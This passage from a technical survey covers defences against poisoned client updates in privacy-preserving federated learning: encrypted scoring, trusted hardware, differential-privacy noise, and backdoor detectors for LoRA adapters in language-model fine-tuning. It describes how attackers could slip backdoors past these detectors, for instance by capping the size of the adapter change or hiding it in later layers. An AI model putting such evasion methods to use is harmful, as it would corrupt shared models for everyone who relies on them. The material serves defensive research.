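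PRoVeFL may reveal more than its designers intended. In the published procedure for FLTrust, each server decrypts its share of a client's update multiplied by $r$ and by the server's reference update. The server knows the reference update, so it can divide it out. If one client colluded by disclosing its own update, the server could then apparently work out $r$ and use it to recover its share of every client's update.

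Encrypted scoring takes less computation when the updates are shortened first. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) protects the full gradients with additive masks and uses homomorphic encryption only to compute similarities between short projections of those gradients.

### Proofs and trusted hardware

A client can also attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update satisfies some condition, such as a length limit. RoFL, which works this way, took 4,742 seconds and 11.4 GB for the 818,000-weight model in Kasyap and colleagues' comparison. A client would normally have to run the detector itself to prove that its reconstruction error was low, so every attacker would get a copy of the detector. The cutoff would also have to be fixed in advance, because a client can't prove that its error is below an average it doesn't know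 yet.

Trusted hardware avoids these problems. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer whose memory the operator can't read and whose code outsiders can verify. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, measured the slowdown with one server and three clients. Training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds took 86 minutes instead of 70 with encrypted connections and Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. The largest increase with TDX was 47%. Intel's older SGX, which protects a single application, roughly doubled the time. However, SGX requires trust in less software, because TDX users must also trust the guest operating system and its administrators.

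Google has moved Gboard's training to such hardware, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones used to compute the gradients, and secure aggregation hid them from the server. Phones now encrypt and upload the training data itself, and protected servers compute the gradients. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and the largest model so far has 10 million weights.

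Google's stated reasons for the change are privacy, speed and access to more devices, but it also limits what attackers can do. Phones no longer send updates, so a compromised phone can't flip, enlarge or replace one. It can still upload poisoned text, but that attack was much weaker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction experiment.

A screen could run inside this system. Attackers could read its code in a public log, but the operator can load parameters such as a detector's weights without publishing them. Screens that test each device separately against a fixed cutoff also fit Google's privacy guarantee better. With a mean cutoff or a spectral filter, one person's data can change which other people's gradients are included, so the operator would need a new privacy analysis.

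### Noise from honest clients

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect what others see. Under ε-differential privacy, changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2 for ε = 0.75 and 148 for ε = 5. A common method limits the length of each contribution and adds Gaussian noise.

If a trusted server adds privacy noise after averaging, it can still screen the noise-free updates. Under *local* differential privacy, clients add the noise before sending their updates, so an honest client acts much like an attacker who sends noise. Li et al. (2020) use noise as an attack but note that it can also protect privacy.

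Suppose a surrogate vector has 3,000 weights and, without noise, an honest client has a reconstruction error of 1 and an attacker an error of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 30 to both errors. This amount varies by only about 0.8 between clients, so the difference of 4 remains visible. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds about 270, and this amount varies by about 7, which hides the difference.

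Attackers don't have to add the noise. In the second case, each attacker could send a vector of length 16 in any direction, and its reconstruction error would look like everyone else's. But if ten of 100 clients sent the same vector, they would add about 2,400 to the round's scatter in that direction, while the honest clients' noise contributes at most about 380 in any one direction. A spectral filter would therefore detect them unless they shortened the vector to about 6.5. Independent noise harms a reconstruction screen more than a spectral filter, at least when the attackers send updates in the same direction.

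Few experiments have tested autoencoders in this setting. Alonso and Alishahi (2024), in *Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, added between 500 and 5,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean MNIST images and varied ε from 0.1 to 30. Despite the title, their autoencoder scored images rather than weight updates, and a federated server normally has no access to the images.

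| ε | Cutoff | Poisoned images found | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | Accuracy of a batch of 200 images | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| 5 to 30 | Loss of each image | 95.7% | 41.0% |

With strong privacy, the method did worse than discarding images at random. The cutoff probably explains part of this. The method rejected a whole batch if accuracy fell 0.2 percentage points below a baseline of about 16%, but accuracy on 200 images varies by about 2.6 points by chance. Roughly half of all clean batches should therefore fail, and with 500 poisoned images the method did lose 51% of the clean images. The results were better with weaker privacy, but losing 41% of the clean data is still a large loss.

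*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on actual updates, with 20 clients and three privacy protocols. In one protocol, the client reports one of two values for each weight, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true value. For ε = 0.75, a weight at the top of its permitted range $c\pm r$ becomes $c+2.8r$ with a probability of 68% and $c-2.8r$ otherwise, so that its average is correct. An attacker can report the high value every time, which pulls the average almost three times as far as the most extreme honest weight. Honest and malicious updates are equally far from the centre of the range, so a length limit can't detect the attack.

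Under the two protocols that use Gaussian noise, two attackers who trained to increase the loss raised the error rate on MNIST from about 5% to at least 84% with plain averaging. Robust aggregation helped less when privacy was strong. At ε = 0.75, attackers making up 5% to 10% of clients were highly effective against these protocols even with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. The strongest attacks assumed that the attacker could intercept honest clients' reports. Wang and colleagues did not test autoencoders or spectral filters.

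### Memory for one round

ResNet-18, the image classifier in Casella's experiment, has about 11 million weights. At 4 bytes each, one update is 44 MB and a round with 100 clients is 4.4 GB, which fits in an ordinary server's memory. For a language model with 7 billion weights, one update is 28 GB and a round with the same number of clients is 2.8 TB. Reading that much from a disk at 5 GB per second takes over nine minutes.

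With plain averaging, the server can add each update to a running total and discard it, so it doesn't need to store the whole round's updates. The same is true of a screen with a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff depends on the round's mean or median, the server has to keep every update until the last client has reported, though it can keep them on disk. A spectral filter can also build its small matrix of dot products one layer at a time.

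A surrogate vector of 3,000 weights takes only 12 kB, but it covers very little of a 7-billion-weight model. If an attacker changes a single matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a random sample of 3,000 contains about seven of the changed weights. To score activations instead, as Hallaji and colleagues do, the server would have to load and run each client's 28 GB model in turn.

### Screening adapters

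Most federated fine-tuning of language models avoids sending full updates. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains two thin matrices beside each selected weight matrix. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) gives the resulting change as

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{q}\,BA$$

where $q$ is the rank and α a scaling constant. As *ProtegoFed* (2026) explains, only these adapter matrices travel between clients and server. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries instead of 16.8 million. If a model has 64 such adapters, one client sends about 34 MB and a round of 100 clients takes 3.4 GB, less than for ResNet-18. That is still 8.4 million weights per client, about ten times as many as in PRoVeFL's largest test.

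Adapters complicate screening because different pairs of matrices $A$ and $B$ can represent the same change, $BA$. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, but an autoencoder that reads $A$ and $B$ separately could give the two versions very different errors. Scoring the product is safer. Averaging the matrices separately can also distort the update. If one client sends $A=B=1$ and another sends $A=B=-1$, both represent a change of +1, but the averaged matrices give a change of 0.

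*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled benign and malicious adapters before federated training begins. The classifier is small because its only input is the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first transformer layer. However, it needs examples of attacks in advance, and an attacker could try to keep the first layer's adapters looking normal and put the malicious change in later layers.

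Other detectors use the singular values of the product of each adapter's two matrices. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) computes five numbers for each of four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest value's share of the total, the entropy of the shares, and a measure of how heavy-tailed the entries are. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a top share of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. A backdoor that concentrates its change in one direction would give singular values more like the first set.

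Simpler measures may work just as well. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), statistics on the size of $BA$ alone perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters. Both detectors examine finished adapters outside federated learning. In federated learning, honest clients' uneven data could make backdoored and clean adapters harder to tell apart. An attacker who knows about the size test can also limit the size of $BA$ during training.

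*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) uses singular values in federated learning, but on parts of the main network rather than on adapters. Its screen, FedMAST, keeps a moving average of how each client's singular-value concentration and entropy deviate from normal, so it can detect an attacker who changes the model gradually. Like LayerCAM-AE, it evaluates a client only after several rounds of participation.

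When clients fine-tune the whole model, *FedLNS* (2026) screens only the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations between other layers. A typical 7-billion-weight model has about 266,000 of these weights, or roughly 1 MB per client. The method needs no labelled attacks, trusted data or separately trained detector. However, it wouldn't work for ordinary LoRA adapters, because standard LoRA freezes the normalisation weights.

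These adapter detectors use classifiers or summary statistics rather than autoencoders. A VAE could take the same inputs, but each adapter supplies only 20 numbers, so to be worth using it would have to outperform a simple detector based on distance from the median.
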